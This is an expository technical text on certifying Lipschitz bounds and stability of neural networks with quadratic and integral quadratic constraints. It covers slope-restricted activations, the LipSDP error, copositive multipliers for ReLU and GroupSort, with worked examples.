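Each of the four properties has a quadratic form.

- **Lipschitz bound.** For two inputs that differ by δd and outputs that differ by δf, we want L²|δd|² − |δf|² ≥ 0.
- **Output set.** We may want aᵀf(d) ≤ c for every input with |d| ≤ 1. Both conditions become quadratic forms if we append the constant 1 to the list of variables, which also takes care of the biases.
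- **Stability.** For a positive definite P, we want V(x) = xᵀPx to shrink by a fixed factor at every step.
- **Induced ℓ2 gain.** Starting from rest, the total energy of e should be at most γ² times the total energy of d.

*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) treats both the Lipschitz bound and the stability condition as special cases of one inequality on (δd, δf). For the stability condition, f is a controller and the two inputs are the current state and the equilibrium.

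For a feedforward network the S-procedure then finishes the job. We drop the equation w = φ(v), treat w as a free vector, and look for an M such that

(property form) − (v, w)ᵀM(v, w) ≥ 0 for all d and w.

The second term is non-negative for the true w, so the property form must be non-negative too. For an output set, we also subtract μ(1 − |d|²), with a weight μ ≥ 0, to account for the input bound |d| ≤ 1.

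As an example, take f(d) = φ(d) + φ(−d), which equals |d| if φ is ReLU. Multiplying the norms of its two weight matrices gives a Lipschitz bound of √2·√2 = 2. For the LMI, write δw₁ and δw₂ for the changes in the two activations' outputs. The slope restriction gives δw₁(δd − δw₁) ≥ 0 and δw₂(−δd − δw₂) ≥ 0. With λ = 1 for both activations and L = 1, the form to check is

δd² − (δw₁ + δw₂)² − 2δw₁(δd − δw₁) − 2δw₂(−δd − δw₂) = (δd − δw₁ + δw₂)².

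A square is never negative, so 1 is a valid Lipschitz bound, and it is exact for |d|. The product of norms is twice as large because it does not account for the two activations receiving inputs of opposite sign.

### Biases and moving equilibria

The Lipschitz bound compares two inputs, so it needs an incremental constraint, which relates differences in the activation function's inputs to differences in its outputs. A stability proof can need one too, because if a recurrent network has a bias b with φ(b) ≠ 0, then x = 0 is not an equilibrium and no Lyapunov function centred on zero can prove convergence.

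If we know an equilibrium x*, with activation inputs v* and outputs w*, we can subtract its equations from those of the trajectory. The biases cancel, and the deviations obey the same matrices as before. The slope restriction gives

(w − w*)((v − v*) − (w − w*)) ≥ 0

for each activation. Calafiore and El Ghaoui conclude that the LMI for the network without biases also proves stability around x*. For example, x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.8φ(x + 1) with φ = ReLU rests at x* = −8/13. The certificate for the version without the bias, V = x² with weight 0.5, carries over once we replace x by x − x* in V.

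Sometimes the equilibrium is uncertain. A constant disturbance or a change in the controlled machine can move it, and it may not exist. Wang and colleagues therefore compare two arbitrary trajectories. Their incremental ℓ2 gain bounds the energy of e − e′ by a multiple of the energy of d − d′, plus a term that depends on the two starting states and vanishes when they are equal. If both trajectories have zero input, the same LMI proves that they converge to each other. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the trajectories still don't settle at a point, so to prove that they do, they also assume that at least one trajectory converges.

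The incremental form also restricts the choice of M. In terms of the deviation s from equilibrium, each activation is φ(v* + s) − φ(v*), which differs between neurons with different v*. Constraints that require all neurons to have the same function may therefore not hold.

### The IQC theorem

For a network with a state, an inequality at each instant is often too weak, and we want multipliers with memory. Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, provide a general theorem for this case. They consider the loop

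v = Gw + g, w = Δ(v) + h,

where G is linear and stable, g and h are disturbances, and Δ is any causal system with bounded gain. Here Δ applies φ at every time, and G is the linear part from w to v. It absorbs the minus sign that earlier formulas wrote separately.

The system Δ satisfies the IQC given by a matrix function Π if

∫ (v̂, ŵ)*Π(iω)(v̂, ŵ) dω ≥ 0

for every finite-energy v and w = Δ(v), where hats denote Fourier transforms. The loop is stable if three conditions hold:

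1. The loop of G and τΔ is well-posed for every τ between 0 and 1.
2. The scaled system τΔ satisfies the IQC for every such τ.
3. There is an ε > 0 such that (G(iω), I)*Π(iω)(G(iω), I) ≤ −εI at every frequency ω.

As in the Zames–Falb argument, the second and third conditions imply that the only finite-energy signal in an undisturbed loop is zero, but the proof must still deal with signals of infinite energy. It does this with a homotopy, gradually scaling Δ up from zero.

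Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in the technical report that preceded the article, carry this out in three steps. They first show that some constant c satisfies ‖v‖ ≤ c‖v − τGΔ(v)‖ for every finite-energy v and every τ. The disturbance that would produce v is v − τGΔ(v), so a finite-energy v is at most c times as large as its disturbance. Next, they show that if the loop is stable at one value of τ, it is stable at any other value less than 1/(c‖G‖‖Δ‖) away. Finally, they start at τ = 0, where the loop is open and therefore stable, and move τ to 1 in steps smaller than this. Since c is the same for every τ, the steps don't need to shrink. If c‖G‖‖Δ‖ were 5, six equal steps would be enough.

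The conditions on τ are easy to forget, and leaving them out can give a false proof. Let G(s) = 2/(s + 1) and Δ(v) = v. The closed loop is ẋ = −x + 2x = x, which is unstable. Yet Δ satisfies the constraint

0.25w² − (v − w)² ≥ 0,

since v = w. On the other side, |G(iω) − 1| = 1 at every frequency, so the form for G equals 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 and the third condition holds. What fails is the second condition, because w = τv satisfies the constraint only for τ ≥ 2/3.

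For networks, these conditions are usually easy to meet. If Π has a positive semidefinite upper-left block and a negative semidefinite lower-right block, then τΔ satisfies the IQC whenever Δ does. The simplest activation constraint has this structure, with 0 and −2λ on its diagonal. If the eigenvalue test for well-posedness passes at τ = 1, it also passes for every smaller τ, since scaling W down only lowers the eigenvalue.

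Several familiar theorems are special cases of the IQC stability theorem. With Π = diag(I, −I), for example, it reduces to a version of the small-gain theorem, which says that a loop is stable if the product of its gains is less than 1.

### The same test in the time domain

The frequency condition must hold at infinitely many frequencies, but for a rational Π the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma turns it into one linear matrix inequality (LMI). A more direct method uses a Lyapunov-like function and gives the gain bound at the same time.

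First, factor the multiplier as Π = Ψ*MΨ, where Ψ is a stable filter and M is a constant matrix. Feed v and w into the filter, starting from rest, and call its output r. The constraint becomes

Σ r(k)ᵀMr(k) ≥ 0.

If Ψ is the identity, r is (v, w) and the constraint applies at each instant separately. Vahedi Noori and colleagues use a filter that stores the last N values of v and w, so r contains v(k), …, v(k−N) and w(k), …, w(k−N). M can then relate values from different times, as a Zames–Falb multiplier does. In their example with two ReLUs, storing three past values lowers the gain bound from 4.017 to 1.136.

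The filter has a state ψ of its own. Stack it with the state of the linear part to get x̂ = (x, ψ). If the filter updates by ψ⁺ = A_ψψ + B_ψ₁v + B_ψ₂w, substituting for v gives the augmented system

x̂⁺ = Âx̂ + B̂₁w + B̂₂d,

where Â has rows (A, 0) and (B_ψ₁C₁, A_ψ), B̂₁ stacks B₁ on B_ψ₁D₁₁ + B_ψ₂, and B̂₂ stacks B₂ on B_ψ₁D₁₂. Both r and e are also linear in (x̂, w, d), so we can write r = R(x̂, w, d) and e = E(x̂, w, d) for known matrices R and E.

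Let V(x̂) = x̂ᵀPx̂ be the storage function, which measures the energy held in the loop. The test is to find P ⪰ 0, an admissible M and a γ such that

V(x̂⁺) − V(x̂) + |e|² − γ²|d|² + rᵀMr < 0

for every non-zero (x̂, w, d), with w again treated as free. In matrix form this is

[Â B̂₁ B̂₂]ᵀP[Â B̂₁ B̂₂] − diag(P, 0, γ²I) + EᵀE + RᵀMR ≺ 0,

where ≺ 0 means negative definite. The left side is affine in P, M and γ², so minimising γ² is a semidefinite program.

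The proof adds up the inequality from time 0 to an arbitrary time T. The differences of V telescope, which leaves

V(x̂(T+1)) + Σ|e|² + Σ rᵀMr ≤ V(x̂(0)) + γ²Σ|d|².

On the left, V is non-negative because P ⪰ 0, and the third term is non-negative because of the constraint on the activations. Dropping both gives Σ|e|² ≤ γ²Σ|d|² when the loop starts from rest, and letting T grow gives the gain bound. To prove stability, we set d = 0. Since the inequality is strict, it still holds after adding ε|x̂|² to the left side for a small ε > 0 and slightly enlarging P to make it positive definite. The sum of |x̂|² is then at most V(x̂(0))/ε for every T, so x̂ converges to zero.

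The scalar loop x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.8φ(x) + d, with e = x, shows the numbers. Take V = 2x², γ = 2 and λ = 1.6. The expression is

2(0.5x − 0.8w + d)² − 2x² + x² − 4d² + 3.2w(x − w).

With s = x − 2d, this simplifies to −0.5s² + 1.6sw − 1.92w², which is never positive because 0.8² = 0.64 is less than 0.5·1.92 = 0.96. Any γ above 2 makes the inequality strict, so the gain is at most 2. This bound is exact for ReLU, because if d = −1 for a long time, x stays negative, ReLU outputs zero, and x approaches −2.

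### Hard and soft constraints

The summation proof uses Σ rᵀMr ≥ 0 up to every finite time T. A constraint with this property is a hard IQC. A soft IQC guarantees the inequality only for the sum over all time, and only for signals of finite energy. The theorem of Megretski and Rantzer needs only a soft IQC, but the dissipation test needs a hard one.

Using a soft constraint in the dissipation test can produce a certificate for an unstable system. Take x(k+1) = 2x(k), which doubles at every step. Let the filter store the previous value, ψ(k) = x(k−1), starting from ψ(0) = 0, and use the constraint

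Σ 15(ψ(k)² − x(k)²) ≥ 0.

For every finite-energy signal the terms cancel in pairs and the sum over all time is exactly zero, so the constraint is a valid soft IQC. Now let V = x² − 8xψ + 17ψ², which is positive definite. Over one step,

V(2x, x) − V(x, ψ) + 15(ψ² − x²) = −11x² + 8xψ − 2ψ²,

and this is negative definite. Every matrix inequality in the test therefore holds. The mistake is in the proof. Up to time T the constraint sums to −15x(T)², which is negative, so dropping it is not allowed. The signal x = 1, 2, 4, … has infinite energy, which is why the soft constraint doesn't apply to it.

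The frequency-domain theorem rules out this mistake. A delay doesn't change a signal's magnitude on the unit circle, so the multiplier here is zero and the third condition fails. The theorem also requires a stable G. Popov's multiplier, the standard example of a soft IQC, relies on a similar cancellation, because its extra term is the integral of a derivative.

One remedy is to account for the missing part of the sum. Carrasco and Seiler (2017), in *Conditions for the equivalence between IQC and graph separation stability results*, give a lower bound on the truncated sum that depends only on the filter's state at time T. In the example this bound is −15ψ², so V − 15ψ² must be non-negative, not just V. But V − 15ψ² can be negative, because its matrix, with rows (1, −4) and (−4, 2), has determinant −14. *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018)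 develops a finite-horizon analysis that accepts soft constraints, for cases where a hard version doesn't exist or is too conservative.

The other remedy is to choose a better filter. Seiler, Packard and Balas, in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, point out that the same Π can give a hard constraint under one factorisation and only a soft one under another. They prove that a hard factorisation exists whenever the upper-left block of Π is strictly positive definite and the lower-right block is strictly negative definite. If the blocks are only semidefinite and the frequency condition holds, a slightly perturbed multiplier has a hard factorisation and a storage function with P ⪰ 0.

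Even a hard factorisation guarantees only that the inequality for Δ holds when the integral is truncated at a finite time. Carrasco and Seiler show this with G = 1/2 and two factorisations of one multiplier. They apply a ten-second sine wave with unit energy and integrate the inequality for G up to a time T. Both integrals settle at −1.25 as T grows, as expected. But with a triangular filter the integral is positive for T up to about 2.8 seconds, while with a filter whose inverse is also stable it stays negative throughout. The second factorisation is "doubly hard", meaning that both inequalities hold under truncation.

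The sign of P matters in the time domain for a similar reason. Seiler and colleagues show that the frequency condition is equivalent to an LMI in which P can be any symmetric matrix. The dissipation test requires P ⪰ 0 but drops the conditions on τ. For the unstable loop with G(s) = 2/(s + 1), the LMI has solutions only for P between −0.5 and −0.125, so the dissipation test correctly fails to certify stability.

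Constraints on activations are often automatically hard, because an inequality that holds at every instant also holds for every partial sum. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also prove that the constraints they build from stored values are hard. *Scaled Graph Containment for Feedback Stability* (2026) extends this to components with memory by showing that the soft and hard versions are equivalent if the multiplier is constant and has a positive definite upper-left block and a negative definite lower-right block.

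### Adding a delay or another component

The loop containing the network may also include an actuator that saturates, a delay in the measurements, or dynamics that the model omits. We can pull out each of these as we did the activations, with its own input p, output q, filter and matrix M_i. We then add the filter states to x̂ and the outputs q to w as free variables, and for each constraint we add a term α_i r_iᵀM_i r_i with α_i ≥ 0 to the LMI. Wang and colleagues use this construction to certify a network and an uncertain component together, with incremental constraints for both.

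For a small example, add a delayed term to the scalar loop:

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.8φ(x(k)) + βx(k−τ),

where τ is an unknown constant delay and x is zero before time 0. Let q(k) = x(k−τ). A delay can't add energy, so Σ(x² − q²) ≥ 0 up to every finite time, which is a hard constraint. With V = x², a weight λ = 0.8 for the activation and α = 0.5 for the delay, the expression to check is

(0.5x − 0.8w + βq)² − x² + 1.6w(x − w) + 0.5(x² − q²).

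This is negative definite for 0 ≤ β < 0.5. One set of numbers therefore proves stability for all these β, every delay, and every φ with φ(0) = 0 and slopes in [0, 1]. Stability fails at β = 0.5 because, with φ = 0, the loop can stay at a constant non-zero value once the delay line has filled.

Describing two components by a single gain loses much of this precision. Megretski and Rantzer consider a saturation in series with an unknown delay. A Zames–Falb multiplier proves their loop stable for every positive loop gain when there is no delay, but once the delay is included, a bound on the gain of the pair proves stability only for loop gains up to about 1.37. This bound does not use any limit on the delay's length.

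To use the delay's length τ, we need a constraint that depends on frequency. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (Pfifer and Seiler, 2015) works with the difference between the delayed and the original signal. At frequency ω this difference is the original multiplied by e^(−iωτ) − 1, which is small when ωτ is small. One constraint confines this factor to a circle around zero that grows with frequency. Another uses a smaller circle, centred halfway between zero and the factor.

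The frequency response of a linear loop shows that it can tolerate a delay of up to 2.05 seconds. Combining the energy constraint with the circle around zero proves stability only up to 0.06 seconds. Replacing that circle with the smaller one raises the proven limit to 1.96 seconds. With polynomial nonlinearities in the plant, the energy constraint and the smaller circle prove stability up to 1.09 seconds.

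Pfifer and Seiler warn that the smallest circle isn't always the best choice, and recommend giving the solver many constraints and letting it set their weights. In the linear example, the solver gave the energy constraint a weight of 5310 and the smaller circle a weight of 7210. At a single frequency, weighted sums of two such circles describe their overlap as tightly as any one circle can, but with three or more, some information may be lost.

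## Choosing the constraints that describe the activations

A certificate can use only those facts about the activations that M expresses. With a larger set of valid matrices, the solver can prove bounds that are at least as tight, but it has more unknowns to handle. Sums and positive multiples of valid matrices are also valid, so we can combine any of the sets below. Several useful constraints hold when v and w are the activations' actual inputs and outputs, but not when they are differences between two evaluations of the network. The first version of a well-known method for bounding Lipschitz constants mistakenly applied such a constraint to differences.

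### One weight per neuron

For n activations with slopes between α and β, the simplest choice of M has rows (−2αβΛ, (α+β)Λ) and ((α+β)Λ, −2Λ), where Λ is diagonal with entries λᵢ ≥ 0. Written out, the constraint is

2 Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αvᵢ)(βvᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0.

With α = 0 and β = 1, this is the sector inequality from the earlier examples, with one unknown for each neuron. No term involves more than one neuron, so different neurons may have different activation functions. The constraint also holds for differences, because a slope restriction is defined in terms of differences. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose slopes lie in [0, 1/4], satisfies only the version for differences, because it isn't zero at zero.

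The same slope bounds allow a much larger set of matrices. Each output is wᵢ = δᵢvᵢ for some gain δᵢ between 0 and 1. Let M have rows (X, Y) and (Yᵀ, Z). Then M is valid for every combination of gains exactly when

X + YΔ + ΔYᵀ + ΔZΔ ⪰ 0

for every diagonal Δ with entries in [0, 1], where ⪰ 0 means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. That is an infinite list of conditions. But if the diagonal entries of Z are zero or negative, the corresponding quadratic form is concave in each gain separately, so its lowest value occurs where every gain is 0 or 1. It is then enough to check 2ⁿ matrices. Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, use these "polytopic bounding" multipliers. M now has n(2n+1) unknowns, and ten neurons already require 1,024 matrix inequalities. These constraints hold for differences too.

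### Coupling identical neurons

If two neurons apply the same φ, the slope restriction also covers the chord between their two inputs. So w₁ − w₂ = s(v₁ − v₂) for some s between 0 and 1, and

(w₁ − w₂)[(v₁ − w₁) − (v₂ − w₂)] = s(1 − s)(v₁ − v₂)² ≥ 0.

When v₁ = v₂, the left side is −(w₁ − w₂)², so the inequality forces w₁ = w₂. Constraints on separate neurons don't guarantee this, because they allow w₁ = v₁ and w₂ = 0.

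Adding the pair terms and the single-neuron terms gives 2wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0, for which M has rows (0, Qᵀ) and (Q, −Q − Qᵀ). A pair term with weight q adds q to the two neurons' diagonal entries in Q and subtracts q from the two entries that link them. We can build every symmetric doubly hyperdominant matrix from these two kinds of terms.

Q doesn't have to be symmetric. Take Q with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and write u = v − w. The claim is then

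w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ − w₁u₂ ≥ 0.

The first two products are never negative, so only a positive w₁u₂ could violate the inequality. Then v₁ and v₂ have the same sign. If |v₁| ≥ |v₂|, then |u₁| ≥ |u₂|, so w₁u₁ ≥ w₁u₂. Otherwise |w₂| ≥ |w₁|, so w₂u₂ ≥ w₁u₂. For more neurons, the lever argument of Willems and Brockett proves the inequality for every doubly hyperdominant Q, which has n² unknowns. Since v stacks the inputs of all layers, Q can link neurons in different layers, as long as they share φ.

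If φ is odd, as tanh is, the linking entries may have either sign, like the weights of a Zames–Falb multiplier. Each diagonal entry must then be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and at least the corresponding sum for its column.

Willems included the general theorem in his 1971 book *The Analysis of Feedback Systems*. D'Amato, Rotea and colleagues brought constraints for repeated nonlinearities into the IQC framework in 2001, and Kulkarni and Safonov characterised all multipliers for repeated monotone functions in 2002.

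### Why coupling fails for differences

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced LipSDP, which bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by semidefinite programming, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The most accurate of its three versions used the pair terms above, but with differences in place of values. It relied on a lemma that implied

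(δw₁ − δw₂)[(δv₁ − δw₁) − (δv₂ − δw₂)] ≥ 0

for any two neurons with the same φ.

Two ReLUs give a counterexample. Let the first neuron's input rise from 0 to 1, so its output rises by 1, and let the second's rise from −1 to 0, so its output stays at 0. Both inputs change by 1, and the left side is (1 − 0)[(1 − 1) − (1 − 0)] = −1. The proof of the pair inequality doesn't carry over to changes because it needs both neurons to apply the same function, and the function that turns input changes into output changes depends on the starting point, which differs between these two neurons.

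Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found the error and showed how far wrong the resulting bound can be. Their network is

f(d) = tanh(d + 1) − tanh(d − 1) − 0.5,

which stays within 0.085 of cos d for d between −π/2 and π/2. Both neurons receive the same input change, so the pair term is −(δw₁ − δw₂)², and the output changes by δw₁ − δw₂ up to sign. Subtracting twice the pair term in the Lipschitz test leaves

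L²δd² − (δw₁ − δw₂)² + 2(δw₁ − δw₂)²,

which is never negative, even for L = 0. The faulty test would therefore certify that the output never changes, although the steepest slope of f is about 0.93. With one weight per neuron, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 proves L = 1.

The correction is to allow only diagonal weights. LipSDP's other two versions, with one weight per neuron or one per layer, already had diagonal weights, and the 2019 comparison with other methods used those two. Later papers state the method with diagonal weights, among them *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) and *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023, first author Fazlyab).

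Control theorists already knew that the same problem arises when multipliers relate signals at different times. Kulkarni and Safonov showed in 2002 that multipliers with memory do not, in general, preserve incremental positivity, meaning that the inequality can fail for the difference between two trajectories. The two-ReLU example also applies here if we treat its two neurons as one ReLU at two different times. Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025) describe the consequences in *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*. Even if a loop passes a Zames–Falb test, two inputs whose difference has finite energy can produce outputs whose difference has infinite energy. A periodic input can also produce a response that has a longer period or appears chaotic.

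Constant offsets are less harmful because deviations from a steady input pass through the same slope-restricted function at every time. Multipliers that link one neuron's values at different times therefore remain valid, provided they don't require φ to be odd.

Some coupling is possible even for differences. Pauli, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers*, call the restriction to diagonal matrices necessary. That is true when M has rows (0, T) and (T, −2T). If neuron i has gain 1 and neuron j has gain 0, while all other inputs stay fixed, the constraint becomes 2Tᵢⱼδvᵢδvⱼ ≥ 0, which fails for some choice of signs unless Tᵢⱼ = 0. But M can have a different block structure. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, prove that

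(δv₁ − δv₂)² + 2δw₁δw₂ ≥ 0.

The second term is negative only if the two neurons move in opposite directions. In that case |δw₁δw₂| ≤ |δv₁δv₂|, so the sum is at least δv₁² + δv₂². The result is stated for ReLU, but the proof assumes only that the slopes lie in [0, 1], so it also covers tanh.

They also derive the complete set of quadratic constraints for differences of ReLUs and apply it to a network with three ReLUs. Diagonal weights give a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528, and adding the new pair terms doesn't change it. The complete set lowers the bound to 1.1817 but increases the computing time from 0.3 to 3.6 seconds. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the bound is exact to the digits shown.

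A matrix is in this complete set, meaning that it is valid for differences of ReLUs, exactly when it is valid for every combination of gains in [0, 1]. This is because when a ReLU's input moves from −a to b, with a and b non-negative, its input changes by a + b and its output by b, so every slope between 0 and 1 can occur, in each neuron independently of the others. Knowing that the neurons are all ReLUs therefore gives no quadratic constraints beyond those that follow from their slopes.

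### Constraints that only ReLU satisfies

For actual values, ReLU satisfies much more than its slope restriction. Its output obeys

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0,

and no other function meets all three conditions. The last one, complementarity, is an equation, so its weight can have either sign. The other two give non-negative quantities that we can multiply together, even across neurons. Weighting all the products gives

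(w − v)ᵀQ₁(w − v) + wᵀQ₂w + 2wᵀQ₃(w − v) ≥ 0,

where Q₁ and Q₂ are symmetric with non-negative entries, and Q₃ has non-negative entries off the diagonal and arbitrary ones on it. The corresponding M has rows (Q₁, −Q₃ᵀ − Q₁) and (−Q₃ − Q₁, Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃ + Q₃ᵀ), with n(2n+1) unknowns in total. Choosing Q₁ = Q₂ = 0 and Q₃ = −Q recovers the doubly hyperdominant constraints, so adding those separately gains nothing. The conditions on row and column sums are no longer needed.

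A loop with two ReLUs shows the benefit:

x₁⁺ = 0.7(w₁ − w₂), x₂⁺ = 0.7(w₂ − w₁), w = φ(x).

If φ(x) = x, which has slope 1, the state (1, −1) grows by a factor of 1.4 at every step. No test that covers all functions with slopes in [0, 1] can therefore prove this loop stable. For ReLU, take V = x₁² + x₂². Its change over one step is

0.98(w₁ − w₂)² − x₁² − x₂².

Add 1.96w₁w₂, which is non-negative because both outputs are, and 2w₁(x₁ − w₁) + 2w₂(x₂ − w₂), which is zero by complementarity. The result is

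−(x₁ − w₁)² − (x₂ − w₂)² − 0.02(w₁² + w₂²),

which is negative unless x = 0, so the loop is stable. The difference can be large in gain bounds as well. For the two-ReLU network with a static bound of 4.017, Vahedi Noori and colleagues get only 14.22 from static constraints that use the slope restriction but not the other properties of ReLU.

These extra constraints do not carry over to differences in activations between two inputs. One ReLU's output can rise while another's falls, which makes δw₁δw₂ negative, and complementarity becomes an inequality. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by bounding how far the output can move from its value at one fixed input d₀. Since f(d₀) is known, only the activations at the other input are unknown, and all the ReLU constraints apply to them. The paper also appends the constant 1 to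 (v, w), so the test can use the linear inequalities w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v directly. The resulting set of multipliers contains the coupled multipliers that Fazlyab and colleagues used in a separate method for output sets. The coupling is correct there because it compares neurons at the same network input.

### Copositive matrices and the complete set for ReLU

When φ is ReLU, the vector z = (w − v, w) has no negative entries. So zᵀQz ≥ 0 is a valid constraint whenever Q is copositive, meaning that xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every vector x without negative entries. Copositive matrices include all matrices with non-negative entries and all positive semidefinite matrices. Ebihara, Waki and colleagues introduced copositive multipliers for recurrent networks.

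Testing whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete. A single nonnegative vector z with zᵀQz < 0 proves that Q isn't copositive, but no efficient general method is known for confirming that it is. To see why the problem is hard, let A be the matrix of a graph, with a 1 for each pair of connected points and 0 elsewhere, and let J be the matrix of ones. Then k(J − A) − J is copositive exactly when the graph has no group of more than k points that are all connected to each other. A fast copositivity test would therefore give a fast way to find the largest such group, which is an NP-hard problem.

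The usual substitute is to require Q = S + N, with S positive semidefinite and N non-negative in every entry. A solver can handle this condition, and it covers all copositive matrices of size up to 4×4. Some 5×5 copositive matrices can't be written this way, such as the Horn matrix, whose first row is (1, −1, 1, 1, −1) and whose other rows are each the previous row shifted by one place.

The S part of the multiplier zᵀQz adds a term that is non-negative for all v and w, whether or not w = φ(v). Such a term only makes the matrix inequality harder to satisfy, so setting S = 0 loses nothing and leaves exactly the constraints with Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃.

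Ebihara and colleagues tested these multipliers on a recurrent network with six ReLUs, varying two of its weights by amounts a and b. Adding them to the doubly hyperdominant and polytopic multipliers proved stability for a larger set of (a, b). A scaled small-gain test using only the products wᵢwⱼ proved stability at a = 1 and b = 1.4, where the two older types of multiplier together failed. Over the whole range, though, the older types covered a much larger area than these products alone.

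Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues describe every quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. Once the signs of the n inputs are fixed, ReLU is linear, with w equal to v for the positive inputs and zero for the rest. The quadratic form of M can then be written in terms of the absolute values |vᵢ|, which are non-negative. So M is valid exactly when the resulting matrix is copositive for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns. For a single ReLU and M with rows (x, y) and (y, z), the conditions are x ≥ 0 for negative inputs and x + 2y + z ≥ 0 for positive ones.

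The set is complete, meaning it contains every valid M. Only two functions satisfy all its constraints, ReLU and the flipped ReLU min(0, v). Both satisfy the same quadratic constraints of this type because a quadratic form doesn't change when v and w both change sign. The result covers constraints that apply at a single instant and have no constant term. A stability test that uses it can still fail if proving the loop stable requires a Lyapunov function that isn't quadratic. Leaky ReLU is a weighted sum of v and ReLU(v), so a substitution gives its complete set as well.

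Imposing the S + N condition for each sign pattern makes the search a semidefinite program, but the number of patterns limits it to small n. In an example with four ReLUs, a factor α scales their effect on the rest of the loop. The complete set proves stability for α up to about 1.10, while a single multiplier zᵀQz with free complementarity weights proves it only up to about 0.70. Computing 20 gain bounds took 22.1 seconds with the complete set and 17.5 seconds with the smaller set.

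Vahedi Noori and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the smaller set leaves out some valid constraints. The S + N condition explains it better, because with exact copositivity the two sets are equal. To see why, consider a valid constraint as a quadratic form in z. For one neuron, let p = w − v and q = w, and let a² and b² be the coefficients of p² and q². The complementarity weight is free, so we can choose it to make the coefficient of pq equal to 2ab, which makes the quadratic part in p and q equal to (ap + bq)². Along any segment on which ap + bq is constant, the whole form is linear, so its lowest value is at an end, where p or q is zero and the form was already non-negative. A similar argument works if a or b is zero. Repeating this for every neuron gives a copositive Q.

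In the four-ReLU example, the smaller set needs one copositive 8×8 matrix, and S + N is too strict a condition at that size. The complete set needs sixteen copositive 4×4 matrices, for which S + N is exact. With only two ReLUs, Q is 4×4, so the constraints with Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are as strong as the complete set.

### Using known ranges of the inputs

If the network's input stays in a known region, each neuron may operate on only part of its activation's graph. Suppose each input dⱼ lies within rⱼ of a central value. Then each vᵢ in the first layer lies within Σⱼ|Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ of its value at the central input. Since φ is monotone, applying it to both ends of this interval gives the range of the neuron's output. The same calculation can then be repeated for each later layer.

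A ReLU whose input is always positive satisfies w = v, and one whose input is always negative satisfies w = 0. In both cases we can substitute the equation and remove the neuron from the test. For other neurons we use the diagonal constraint with separate bounds αᵢ and βᵢ. The bounds depend on whether the constraint compares the input with one fixed point or compares any two points in the range. For tanh on [−1, 1], chords that start at zero have slopes between 0.76 and 1, but chords between two arbitrary points can have any slope from 0.42 to 1. Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, cover both kinds of comparison with a definition that takes the two points from two separately chosen sets.

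For ReLU, it matters more whether the constraint compares two arbitrary points or compares each point with a fixed point. If the input range contains zero in its interior, the slope between two arbitrary points can still be anything from 0 to 1, so restricting the range doesn't tighten the constraint for differences. But if the inputs lie in [−1, 3], the slope between any other point and the fixed point v* = 1 is at least 1/2.

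Local bounds can prove stability where global ones cannot, as in the loop

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.5 tanh x.

The sector [0, 1] includes the zero function, for which x grows by 20% at each step, so a global proof is impossible. Trajectories that start with |x| above about 2.46 do in fact diverge. On |x| ≤ 1, the gain of tanh lies between 0.76 and 1, and each step reduces |x| to at most 0.82 times its previous value. Trajectories that start in this range therefore stay in it, which the proof requires because the gain bounds hold only there. For neural controllers, Pauli and colleagues add a second matrix inequality to ensure that trajectories stay inside the assumed range.

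Interval calculations ignore the relations between neurons. If two neurons have the same output between 0 and 1, their difference is zero, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, and *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) points out that bounds of this kind become uninformative when the input region is large.

### Activations that sort their inputs

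GroupSort divides the neurons of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, and its outputs are max(v₁, v₂) and min(v₁, v₂). Neither output is a function of one input alone, so the slope constraints don't apply. If v moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1), the first output rises from 0 to 1 although the first input hasn't changed. This violates the diagonal constraint with equal weights on the two neurons.

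Two other facts take its place. Sorting doesn't change the sum of a group, so the output changes add up to the same total as the input changes. Sorting also never increases the distance between two vectors v and v′. It leaves their lengths the same, and by the rearrangement inequality behind the Zames–Falb multipliers, their inner product is largest when both are in the same order. So for each group, with a weight λ ≥ 0 and a weight γ of either sign,

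λ(|δv|² − |δw|²) + γ[(Σδvᵢ)² − (Σδwᵢ)²] ≥ 0.

M has the blocks λI + γJ and −(λI + γJ) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with J again the matrix of ones. For example, if v = (d, −d) and the network's output is w₁ + w₂, the output is always zero. Including the γ term gives L = 0, which proves this, while the distance bound alone gives L = 2. Pauli, Havens and colleagues extended LipSDP to activations of this kind in 2024.

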